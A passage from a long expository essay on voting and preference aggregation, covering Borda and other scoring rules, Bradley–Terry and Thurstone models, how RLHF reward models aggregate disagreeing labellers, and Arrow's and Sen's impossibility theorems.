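| Rising density | 0.86, 0.69, 0.46 | 1, 4/7, 0 | 60 | 74.3 |
| Uniform | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 1, 1/2, 0 | 60 | 70 |
| Exponential | 1.83, 0.83, 0.33 | 1, 1/3, 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Pareto | 3.20, 1.60, 1.20 | 1, 1/5, 0 | 60 | 52 |

B wins in the first two rows, the third is an exact tie, and A wins in the last. The ballots are the same in every row, so the winner depends on the assumption about utilities.

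Apesteguia and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the density rises, voters like most of the options and their favourites lie close together, so the largest steps should come at the bottom of the ranking. If it falls, voters like few of the options, so the largest steps should come at the top. A bell curve puts most options near the middle, so the largest steps should come at both ends. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the figures in *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) for seven options and a normal distribution are 1, 0.78, 0.63, 0.5, 0.37, 0.22 and 0. The Borda count gives 1, 0.83, 0.67, 0.5, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.

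The best points also depend on the group's aim. Apesteguia and colleagues consider a group that judges each option by the utility of the voter who gains least from it. A scoring rule can only approximate the ideal rule for this aim, and their approximation for three options and a uniform distribution gives 1, 3/4 and 0 points. If the group instead judges each option by the voter who gains most, the approximation gives 1, 1/4 and 0, and A would beat B by 60 to 55.

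The distribution is usually unknown. Borda argued in 1781 that nothing in the ranking A, B, C suggests that B is nearer to A than to C, so the two steps should count equally. *Interpreting the Will of the People* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021) quotes the passage. Another way to represent ignorance is to assume that each voter has one unit of utility to divide among three options, and that every division is equally likely. The points are then 1, 1/3 and 0, as in the exponential case, because dividing independent exponential draws by their sum produces these random divisions. Borda's equal steps make B the winner, while points of 1, 1/3 and 0 leave A and B tied.

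Where some people have given ratings, that data can replace the guess. Boutilier and colleagues show how to choose the points that would have produced the most welfare in a sample of elections with known utilities. With m options, the sample size needed to get within a fixed margin of the best possible points grows roughly in proportion to m log m, though finding the best points for a given sample is computationally hard. They also generated 1,000 elections from the uniform distribution for each of several numbers of voters and options. The best option's welfare was on average less than 1% above the Borda winner's, and never more than 10% above it. This suggests that the Borda count does well in typical elections under the assumption that suits it best, but in the worst case its winner can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the best option's welfare.

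### Weights for criteria

Decision analysts use the same reasoning when one person has to weigh several criteria. A tenant may know that rent matters more than size, and size more than location, without being able to say how much more. If the three weights add up to 1 and every set of weights in this order is equally likely, their average values are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. These are called *rank-order-centroid* weights, because the possible sets of weights form a triangle and the averages lie at its centre, or centroid. The corners of the triangle are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the first weight, 11/18, is the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

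The weights are the exponential utilities 11/6, 5/6 and 2/6, each divided by their sum. The step from first to second is again twice the step from second to third. For criteria, however, the lowest weight cannot be shifted to 0, because that would drop location from the decision.

Suppose one flat scores 100 on rent and 0 on size and location, and another scores 0 on rent and 100 on the other two. Rank-order-centroid weights put the first flat ahead by 61 to 39. Weights that fall in equal steps, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, give both flats 50. A tenant who lists only criteria of roughly similar importance has good reason to doubt the centroid weights, because they assume that very unequal weights are as likely as nearly equal ones.

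### When large electorates find the best option

The best points are derived by assuming that the distribution of preferences treats all options alike, which makes all six rankings of three options equally likely. The chance that 100 voters would use only the two rankings in the example is then 1 in 3^100, so these ballots would be overwhelming evidence against that assumption. Boutilier and colleagues themselves call this model of preferences unrealistic.

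Pivato avoids the problem by taking the rankings as given, whatever produced them, and treating only the utilities behind them as random. For each voter, the model draws one number per option from a fixed distribution and assigns the largest to the voter's first choice, the next largest to the second, and so on. The draws must be independent between voters and unrelated to how each voter ranks the options. Voters may differ in how much they care overall, provided these differences are independent, have the same average for everyone and do not vary without limit. Under these conditions, consider the scoring rule that gives each position its expected utility as points. As the electorate grows, the probability that this rule picks an option whose welfare is within any chosen margin of the maximum approaches 1. With three options and any symmetric distribution of finite variance, the rule is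 the Borda count.

The condition that utilities be unrelated to rankings is the one most likely to fail. It fails for both the mild and the keen majority, because in each case the 60 voters value their second choice very differently from how the other 40 value theirs. It also fails when voters with different rankings have different amounts at stake. Suppose the right points are 1, 1/5 and 0, so that A leads B by 60 to 52, but each of the 40 voters has twice as much at stake as each of the 60. The expected sums are then 60 for A and 92 for B, so the points elect the wrong candidate. A larger electorate with the same proportions would make that error more certain.

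Pivato proves similar results for other methods. If voters approve exactly the options they find good enough, and the utilities of good and bad options come from two separate distributions, approval voting finds the best option in a large enough electorate. Averaging noisy ratings also works if the errors are independent and average zero. In one example, with utilities between −9 and 9, an electorate of 600,000 has a 99% chance of choosing an option whose average utility is within about 1% of that range of the best possible average. Errors that many voters share, such as a common misunderstanding of a policy, would not cancel out.

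The Condorcet winner can also have the greatest welfare. For any two options A and B, each voter has a utility difference, their utility for A minus their utility for B. A majority prefers A if the median difference is positive, and A has more welfare if the mean difference is positive. When the median and the mean have the same sign for every pair of options, a Condorcet winner exists and has the greatest welfare. In the keen majority, the median is 0.9 and the mean is 0.14, so majority comparison elects A, which also has more welfare. In the mild majority, the median is 0.1 but the mean is −0.34, so majority comparison elects A even though B has more welfare.

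### Are the options in between evidence of intensity?

The economist Eric Maskin offers a different defense of the Borda count, based on weakening Arrow's independence axiom. That axiom allows the group's order of two options to depend only on how each voter orders those two. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2025) argues that this is too strict because it stops a rule from responding to how strongly voters feel. Maskin's weaker condition also lets the result depend on how many options each voter places between the two. A voter who ranks four other applicants between Ann and Bob probably cares more about the choice between them than a voter who ranks Bob directly below Ann.

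The ballots A, B, C and C, A, B show why this condition points towards equal steps. Both place A directly above B. With points of 1, s and 0, the first ballot gives A a lead of 1 − s over B and the second gives A a lead of s. Maskin's condition requires these leads to be equal, so s must be 1/2. Maskin's theorem shows that the Borda count is the only rule, with or without points, that satisfies this condition together with several other axioms that nearly all familiar voting rules satisfy. The proof assumes a continuum of voters, an idealised electorate in which no single voter has any weight. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the theorem to finite electorates by adding an axiom that small changes in voters' preferences should not affect the election outcome too much.

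The condition also keeps part of the appeal of Arrow's axiom. In the final draft, Maskin (2024) describes a spoiler as an option A that makes B lose to C when some voters rank A high, although B beats C when everyone ranks A low. Under plurality, this happens whenever A takes enough first places from B. Under the Borda count, moving A from the bottom of a ballot to the top leaves the point gap between B and C unchanged.

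A new option can still cause trouble if it lands between two others. Suppose someone nominates A2, a near-copy of A that every voter ranks directly below A. The 60 voters now have A2 between A and B, so A's lead over B on their ballots doubles from 1 point to 2. The other 40 still have only C between B and A. The Borda winner changes from B to A. B's supporters can respond with copies of their own:

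| Options | Points for A | Points for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 120 | 140 | B |
| A, A2, B, C | 220 | 180 | A |
| A, A2, B, B2, C | 280 | 280 | Tie |
| A, A2, B, B2, B3, C | 340 | 380 | B |

Nobody's feelings about A and B changed at any stage. Condorcet was criticizing this kind of dependence when he complained in 1788 that Borda's method "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments".

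The objection is serious, but the options between A and B still indicate how far apart the two are if options are spread along each voter's scale more or less independently, as in the model with random utilities. Copies of A are bunched together by design, so counting them as separate steps exaggerates the distance. The evidence is better when the list of options is fixed in advance and nobody can add near-copies, as with applicants who each applied on their own. Plurality has the opposite weakness, because copies can take first places away from A. If 25 of the 60 voters preferred A2 to A, A would keep only 35 first places and lose to B, which has 40.

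### How people combine other people's rankings

Ambuehl and Bernheim tested how people choose for a group when they know only its members' rankings. In January 2021, 405 students in Zurich acted as "social planners" for groups of five online workers. Each worker had ranked five tasks, such as labelling images or filtering hate speech, and would receive $15 for completing one of them. The planners chose between ways of assigning the tasks. They saw how each worker ranked these assignments but not what the assignments were, so they could not rely on their own view of which tasks were pleasant. One planner in four was choosing for a real group, but did not know which decision was the real one.

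The main analysis used 17 sets of rankings over three options. One of them has the same form as the example with 60 and 40 voters, but with three workers and two. The table shows it with two others, relabelled so that A is always the majority's favourite:

| Rankings | B wins if s is above | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers: A, B, C; 2 workers: B, C, A | 1/3 | 13% | 86% |
| 3 workers: A, B, C; 2 workers: C, B, A | 3/5 | 38% | 61% |
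| 4 workers: A, B, C; 1 worker: C, B, A | 4/5 | 70% | 29% |

Nobody ranks B first in the second and third rows. Even so, most planners chose B over the option that three of the five workers ranked first, and 29% chose it over the option that four of the five ranked first.

Ambuehl and Bernheim then matched each planner's 17 choices to the closest of 22 rules, along with reversed versions that pick what the workers liked least. About 62% of planners best fitted a rule with s above 1/2, which favours compromise even more than the Borda count. The Borda count and near-antiplurality (s above 4/5) were the two most common rules, together accounting for 30% to 40% of planners depending on the matching method. Fewer than 5% followed majority comparison, and about 1% or fewer followed plurality. Even allowing for every possible way of resolving majority cycles, only 10.6% elected Condorcet winners.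 The rules fitted the choices well, with 42% of planners following their assigned rule in all 17 cases. On average, planners behaved as if they had chosen at random in fewer than two cases.

The planners also seemed to treat the other options as evidence of how strong the workers' preferences were, much as Borda and Maskin recommend. Planners mostly kept to their earlier choice when the experimenters made an unchosen option unavailable but left it in the displayed rankings, whereas many switched when it was removed from the rankings as well. The planners' guesses about how much pay workers would want for their first, second and third choices also correlated with the points that best fitted the planners' decisions. But the guesses did not fully explain those decisions, and planners apparently gave some weight to the ranks themselves.

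This is strong evidence that people who choose for others care more about avoiding last choices than about granting first choices. Samples of the general population in the United States and Sweden gave similar results when choosing between charities, so the finding does not seem limited to Swiss students. The finding is weaker evidence about which points produce the most welfare. A planner with s = 3/4 might believe that most second choices are nearly as good as first choices, or might want to protect whoever does worst. Under a uniform distribution, Apesteguia and colleagues' approximation for the worst-off voter gives s = 3/4, while the sum of utilities gives s = 1/2.

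## Inferring scores from how often one option beats another

A positional scoring rule sets the gaps between scores using a formula or a guess about utilities. Repeated choices can be used to estimate these gaps from people's behaviour. People asked to pick the heavier of two weights rarely err when one is twice as heavy as the other, but often err when they differ by a few grams. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) calls this pattern perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology, and it also appears in matters of taste, such as favourite colours. If people choose less consistently between options that are closer together, then how often they choose each option is a clue to the distance between them.

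### Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, turned this clue into a formula. Suppose a judge compares samples of handwriting. Each time the judge looks at a sample, its apparent quality varies around a typical value, and the judge picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. If the variation follows a bell curve, then

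S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the scores of the two samples, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their apparent quality, and r is the correlation between their apparent qualities. The value x is the z-score that corresponds to the win rate on a normal curve, which is 0 for a win rate of 50% and 0.67 for 75%. In Thurstone's simplest case, the standard deviations are equal and the correlation is zero, so a 75% win rate means the scores differ by 0.95 standard deviations.

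The Bradley–Terry model replaces the bell curve with a similar curve that makes the arithmetic easier:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between A's score a and B's score b equals the logarithm of the odds that A beats B. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is log 3, or about 1.10. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is 2 log 3, the odds are 9 to 1, and A should beat C 90% of the time. The simplest case of Thurstone's model gives 91%. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that the two models usually fit data about equally well. Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1928 for ranking chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

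Statisticians usually choose the scores that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. When choices follow the formula, this method recovers the true scores from enough data, as proved in a large literature cited in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). The scores are cardinal, but their zero is arbitrary and their unit is set by the amount of noise, so a gap of 1.10 measures the distance between two options relative to how inconsistently people choose.

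### When the scores mean something

A single set of scores has to fit every comparison. If A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C only 75% of the time, no scores fit, because the gap between A and C would have to be both log 3 and 2 log 3. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact test, which is that the log odds must sum to zero around every cycle of options. Software will still produce scores when the data fail this test, but those scores can reverse the ranking people would give after careful thought. A reversal is also possible when the data pass. For example, a steady bias towards concise answers passes the test, but the scores then measure both bias and quality.

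The noise must also have a known shape and the same spread for every pair. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gave an example with three handwriting samples, A, B and C. Judges disagree more about B than about A, and more about C than about B, with the standard deviation growing by half each time. B beats A in 71% of comparisons, and C beats B just as often. But the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B, because with more noise it takes a bigger gap to produce the same win rate.

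With no assumptions about noise, choice frequencies show nothing about preferences. Suppose a person's utility for X is 1 higher than for Y on 60% of occasions and 2 lower on the other 40%. The person chooses X more often, although Y is better by 0.2 on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to avoid this mistake. People decide faster when the gap is larger, so this person chooses Y quickly and X slowly. They prove that X must be at least as good on average if, over many repetitions, the choices of X made by any given moment are at least as numerous as the choices of Y. Here the early choices are all for Y, so the condition fails and nobody would draw the wrong conclusion. (Liu and Netzer later applied the same idea to happiness surveys.)

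Finally, the comparisons have to link all the options. However the options are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. If B always beats C and there are no other options, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite. If nobody compares the two groups, the gap could be anything. Weak links cause a milder version of the problem. Developers of language models may save money by letting an AI judge the easy pairs and paying people to judge only the hardest. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that the fitted scores then rank options accurately within each cluster but are a poor guide to the distance between clusters.

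### What happens when voters disagree

Most datasets pool choices from many people, and the fitted model treats their disagreement as if one person were choosing inconsistently. In the election where 60 voters rank A over B over C and 40 rank B over C over A, every voter is consistent. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

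| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The scores put A, the Condorcet winner, second to B, even though a majority prefers A to B. This happens because maximum likelihood makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. For example, A's actual win rates, 60% and 60%, and its fitted ones, 42% and 78%, both add up to 120%. An option with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so it must have more actual wins too. The fitted scores therefore follow the order of the Borda counts, which are 140 for B, 120 for A and 40 for C. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for any number of options, provided every pair is equally likely to come up. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a similar short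 proof.

The result depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compare A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs, A and B get equal scores. If they compare A with B even more often, A comes first. Whoever decides which pairs to show can therefore change the winner without changing any voter's preferences.

The sizes of the gaps are no more reliable here. The scores would be the same for the mild majority, which finds B almost as good as A, and for the keen majority, which finds B hardly better than C. Voters who always pick the option they prefer never vary their choices, so there is no variation from which to infer how strong their preferences are. Thurstone saw this danger and thought it safe to pool judges only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

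Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A minority needs that information badly. Pairwise choices record the majority's slight preference and the minority's strong one in the same way, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. If users could report their utilities directly, fitting scores to those reports by least squares would recover the average utility of each answer.

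Modelling the different types of voter separately would help, but pairwise choices alone are not enough. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences in a population requires rankings of three or more options.

### How much welfare can the fitted scores lose?

These questions have become practical because developers train language models on pairwise choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons and train the language model to produce responses with high scores, called rewards. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked whether a model trained this way has high average utility for users who disagree.

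In the model used by Gölz and colleagues, each voter has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of choosing X over Y is 1 / (1 + e^−βd), where d is the voter's utility for X minus their utility for Y. A higher β means more decisive voters. At β = 4.6, a voter choosing between options with utilities of 1 and 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time. They measure a rule by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the option the rule picks.

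If one voter answered the same questions many times, we could infer that voter's utilities up to a constant from the frequencies, and a rule could find the best option. With many anonymous voters who each answer once, even unlimited data may not be enough, because the curve is S-shaped. At β = 4.6, a utility difference of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better option from 50% to 61%, while a difference of 1 raises it to 99%, so a preference ten times as strong moves the win rate only about four times as far.

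Suppose about 19% of voters value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel out, so A wins half of its comparisons against every rival. The other options also tie with each other, so every win rate is 50%. No rule can identify A from these rates, although A's average utility is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.08. As the weak preferences become weaker and the minority shrinks to match, the ratio of A's average utility to that of the others approaches 2.34.

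The noise helps A here. If everybody always chose the option they preferred, A would lose each comparison by 81 to 19. A draws level because the 81% barely care and so often pick the option they like less.

For any β, this example sets a limit of β/2 × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) for every rule that is given one comparison per voter. The limit is close to β/2 when β is large. A rule that is given several comparisons from each voter might use the connections between them. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still holds for rules that rarely elect an option that loses to every other option, and most respected rules have this property.

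The rule called *maximal lotteries* reaches the limit exactly. It chooses the winner at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat them on average in majority comparisons. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always wins. In Condorcet's 60-voter example of a majority cycle, X wins with probability 60%, Y with 25% and Z with 15%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that such cycles can arise even when every individual's preferences are consistent, and that no single set of scores can represent a cycle.

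The Borda count does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large. Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound of 5.5 at β = 4.6. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered that bound to 4.7, twice the limit for the best rules. They proved the same bound for the Copeland rule, which elects the option that wins the most majority comparisons. Plurality is far worse, because similar options split the first-place votes. With 100 options and β = 4.6, its winner can have less than a fortieth of the best option's average utility. Without noise, the rules rank quite differently, and the Borda count's distortion has no finite bound.

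These guarantees are for the worst case, and an average election would lose much less. They depend on utilities and noise being comparable between people. The model gives everyone the same β, so a voter who chooses carelessly looks like a voter who cares little. If careless voters care as much as anyone, the win rates understate their preferences and the guarantees no longer apply.

For language models, RLHF can do much worse than the Borda count, because developers normally keep the trained model close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three responses. The third is by far the most common in the comparisons, but the original model almost never produces it. Most people like the third response best and slightly prefer the first to the second, while a tiny minority loves the second. The scores of the first two responses come almost entirely from comparisons with the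 third, where the minority's few votes are enough to put the second ahead of the first. Since training cannot move the model far enough to produce the third response, it moves the model towards the second, which hardly anyone wants. The loss in such cases grows exponentially with β, and it is unbounded when the pairs are not drawn independently. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on maximal lotteries, keeps the 2.34 guarantee in both settings.

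The same concern applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices between anonymous responses. It shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. The example with A and B illustrates how the choice of pairs can affect which option ranks first.

### Two axioms that fitted rewards can violate

Besides using worst-case ratios, we can judge a rule by whether it meets basic requirements. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested two in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every voter ranks one option above another, the result does too. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the rule to produce the majority's ranking whenever the majority's preferences form a ranking and the rule is able to produce it. The fitted scores for A, B and C violate the second requirement,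 since the majority's ranking is A, B, C and the scores give B, A, C. Fitted scores do satisfy Pareto optimality when each option has its own score.

Reward models have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they calculate each score from features of the response rather than fitting a separate score for each one. Ge and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and prove that maximum likelihood can then violate both axioms.

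Their counterexample is easier to follow with invented features. Suppose responses differ in detail and warmth. Most voters like detail a little and warmth a lot, and the rest dislike detail. Responses A and B are nearly identical, but A is slightly warmer and B is slightly more detailed. Every voter prefers A, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. Suppose also that, because of the other responses in the data, the best fit gives detail a positive weight and warmth a weight near zero. Rankings do not show how strongly the majority values warmth. A and B are so similar that the comparison between them hardly affects the fit. B therefore gets the higher reward, although every voter ranks it lower.

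The theorem covers all the usual convex loss functions, so replacing the Bradley–Terry curve with a similar one would not help. Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that satisfies both axioms. The theorem shows that violations are possible but does not show that they are common. It also assumes fixed features, whereas real reward models learn their features from data.

### Is an option that nearly always wins much better?

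Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise an objection that applies even when there is only one voter. Nearly every time, a response with an obvious spelling error loses to the same response without it, and a response with dangerous medical advice loses to one with accurate advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives both improvements the same size, although correcting the medical advice matters far more.

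Thurstone's full formula helps explain the first case. Two responses that are identical except for a spelling error give almost the same impression at any moment, so the correlation r is close to 1 and the comparison has very little noise. With equal standard deviations of 1, a 99% win rate means a gap of 3.3 when r is 0 but only 0.47 when r is 0.98. The Bradley–Terry model leaves out this correlation, so it exaggerates small differences that are easy to see. Estimating r to correct for this would take many repeated judgments of the same pairs, and preference datasets usually contain only one judgment per pair.

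Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method can always find the best language model from ordinal comparisons alone. One model might be better at answering medical questions and another at writing poems. Two developers could agree about which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which kind of prompt matters more. Their data would be identical, so any method would choose the same model for both developers and be wrong for one of them. The proof assumes that each comparison shows only which response is better. It would not apply if choice frequencies revealed how much better, so the argument's relevance in practice depends on the spelling example.

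*ResponseRank* (2025) argues that training on ordinary comparisons often captures strength of preference implicitly, because stronger preferences produce more consistent choices and the assumptions built into the reward model help fill gaps in the data. This could reduce the problem of having one judgment per pair, but it doesn't resolve the spelling example, where the choices are consistent and the preference is weak.

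To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses. Whitfill and Slocum reported that naming an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. For some of the data, the labellers compared each improvement with a reference improvement instead of naming an amount, and the final dataset pools both kinds of answer.

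They then trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, and tested how well the gaps between each model's scores predicted amounts that neither model had seen. The model trained on amounts had a 56% lower mean squared error. Training on pure noise would not have helped, so this is good evidence that the amounts contain information that the choice-based scores miss. It is not evidence that the amounts measure utility, because both models were tested on the kind of answer that only one of them had learned from. Any stable habit in how labellers name sums would therefore improve that model's predictions. Some of the difference may also come from scale, since squared error penalizes gaps that are too wide or too narrow even if they are in the right proportion to each other.

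Another of Whitfill and Slocum's experiments comes closer to an independent test. Labellers judged pairs of responses to three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred, where the models differed only on those prompts. The method using amounts picked a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for the method using choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. The same people supplied the amounts and the final verdicts, so some may have reached their verdicts by adding up the amounts they had given. Whitfill and Slocum also say they piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which makes the size of the advantage less certain.

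In a full language model, training with amounts and training without them favoured the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. But training with amounts got more of the high-amount comparisons right, so weighting each comparison by the amount people had named raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. Training with amounts did better where the responses differed in substance and worse where they differed in style. This is the expected pattern if the amounts reflect importance, and it is an improvement if the labellers' sense of importance is the right one to follow.

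*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that reward models must learn the size of preferences because comparisons alone leave part of the reward unconstrained. Collecting sizes from several people again raises the question of how to compare one person's preferences with another's. Whitfill and Slocum put their labellers' amounts on a common scale by dividing each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. This removes differences in how freely people name large sums, but it also removes any real difference in how much they care. In a separate small test, their labellers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time.

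## Comparing numbers across people, and Arrow's theorem

When Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, they were deciding how much weight to give one person's numbers relative to another's. Anyone who adds up utilities or ratings has to make the same kind of decision. Arrow's theorem shows how little a group can do if its members supply only rankings. Amartya Sen later proved that knowing how strong each member's preferences are doesn't help unless those strengths can be compared between people.

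### What Arrow proved

Arrow looked for a rule that turns the rankings of a fixed group of voters into one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his five conditions in their modern form. For each condition, the last column of the table names a rule that breaks only that condition.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this one |
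|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Majority comparison, used only where cycles cannot arise |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties | Majority comparison |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the group | A fixed ranking that ignores the voters |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's | Copying one voter's ranking |
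| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two | The Borda count |

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five.

The proof uses Condorcet's cycle. Call a set of voters *decisive* if the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the other voters think. By weak Pareto, the set of all voters is decisive. Split any decisive set into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks A over B over C, the second ranks B over C over A, and everyone else ranks C over A over B. Both parts put B above C, so the group does too. If the group also puts A above C, it agrees with the first part against everyone else, because only the first part ranks A above C. Otherwise, the group puts B above C and C above or level with A, so it puts B above A, which only the second part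 does.

A set of voters that gets its way alone on one pair of options gets its way on every pair. Suppose a set can put A above C against everyone else. Let its members rank A over C over D, and let the others put C above both A and D. The group then puts A above C, and by weak Pareto it puts C above D, so it must put A above D. The others could have ranked A and D either way, so by independence the group puts A above D whenever every member of the set does. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. One of the two parts is therefore decisive, and we can split it again. Repeating this eventually leaves a single voter, who is a dictator.

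Two of Arrow's conditions are easy to question. One is unrestricted domain, which is too demanding when preferences have a known structure. Suppose three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama as cold as possible, and Baby warm. Each bear likes the porridge less the further its temperature is from that bear's favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences like these along a single line, majority comparison always produces a ranking. The middle voter's favourite comes first, so the bears get warm porridge. Restricting preferences in this way avoids Arrow's impossibility result using only rankings.

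Independence is harder to assess. The Borda count violates it. Suppose 60 voters rank A over B over C and 40 rank B over C over A, so B leads A by 140 points to 120. If 21 of the 60 voters move C above B, B drops to 119 and A wins, although nobody has changed their order of A and B. Arrow defended the condition with the case of a candidate who dies after the vote, arguing that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this example doesn't fit the condition, which is about changes in preferences, because only the list of options changes when a candidate dies.

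Gerry Mackie objects that Arrow's condition excludes too much. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would rightly prevent voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln from affecting the group's order of George W. Bush and Al Gore, but it would also exclude their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

### Why cardinal utilities are not enough

Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference. He wrote in 1951 that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. He had learned economics at Columbia from Harold Hotelling, whom he called "a very, very strong ordinalist" in *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987). Whenever Arrow saw a utility function, he translated it into a preference ordering. The economist David Pearce argues in *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) that economists of the period applied logical positivism to welfare without enough reflection,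 and that this did harm. Logical positivism, a philosophy of the 1920s, held that only statements we can verify by observation are meaningful.

Sen showed in 1970 that collecting utilities instead of rankings is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem. He replaced each voter's ranking with a utility function and asked which changes to the numbers leave their meaning unchanged. If each voter's zero and unit are arbitrary, and nothing connects one voter's unit to another's, then doubling one voter's utilities does not change what they mean. A rule that uses only meaningful information must therefore give the same result after the doubling.

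The utilitarian sum fails this test. In the keen majority example, the 60 voters have utilities of 1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C, and the 40 have 1 for B, 0.9 for C and 0 for A.

| Sums of utilities | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 60 | 46 | 36 |
| After doubling the numbers of the 40 | 60 | 86 | 72 |

The winner changes from A to B, although the 40 voters feel exactly as they did before.

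Every other rule except dictatorship fails too, because free rescaling and independence together remove all information about strength of preference. Under independence, a rule can use only each voter's utilities for A and B when it orders those two options. One of the 60 has 1 for A and 0.1 for B. If we divide this voter's utilities by 9 and add 8/9, they become 1 and 0.9, the same as those of a voter in the mild majority. The rule must therefore treat the two voters alike when it orders A and B. We can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order this way, so only the order is left, and Arrow's theorem applies again. After the rescaling, the two voters still differ in their utility for C, which is 8/9 for the first and 0 for the second, but the rule can't use C under independence.

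Asking voters for preferences over lotteries does not help either. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove an impossibility for voters who satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, proves another that holds for both rankings and lottery preferences. Mori requires that district boundaries not affect the result when each district first forms its own preference and then counts in proportion to its population. Suppose one voter prefers X to Y, a second has exactly the opposite preferences and a third is indifferent. X and Y tie if the three vote together, but if the first and third share a district, that district prefers X and counts double, so X wins by 2 to 1. With four or more options, no rule based on rankings can meet this condition, satisfy weak Pareto, and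 treat all voters alike and all options alike. With lottery preferences, the impossibility already holds for three options.

Hillinger replies to Arrow that nobody can avoid comparing people, because any non-unanimous decision implies that the gains outweigh the losses. This is a fair point about decisions, but it leaves open where the comparison should come from. Sen's theorem shows that it cannot come from the voters' separate utility scales. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) consider the most promising way out of Arrow's result to be the use of richer information, including comparisons between people.

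### Which comparisons allow which rules

We can compare people's levels of utility, as in "Ann is worse off than Bob", or their differences in utility, as in "Ann would gain more than Bob would lose", which requires a common unit. Either kind of comparison can make sense without the other. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers treat assumptions about which comparisons are meaningful as limits on the information that a rule may use. The table draws on their results and on those of Kevin Roberts. Its last three rows list only rules that treat all voters alike.

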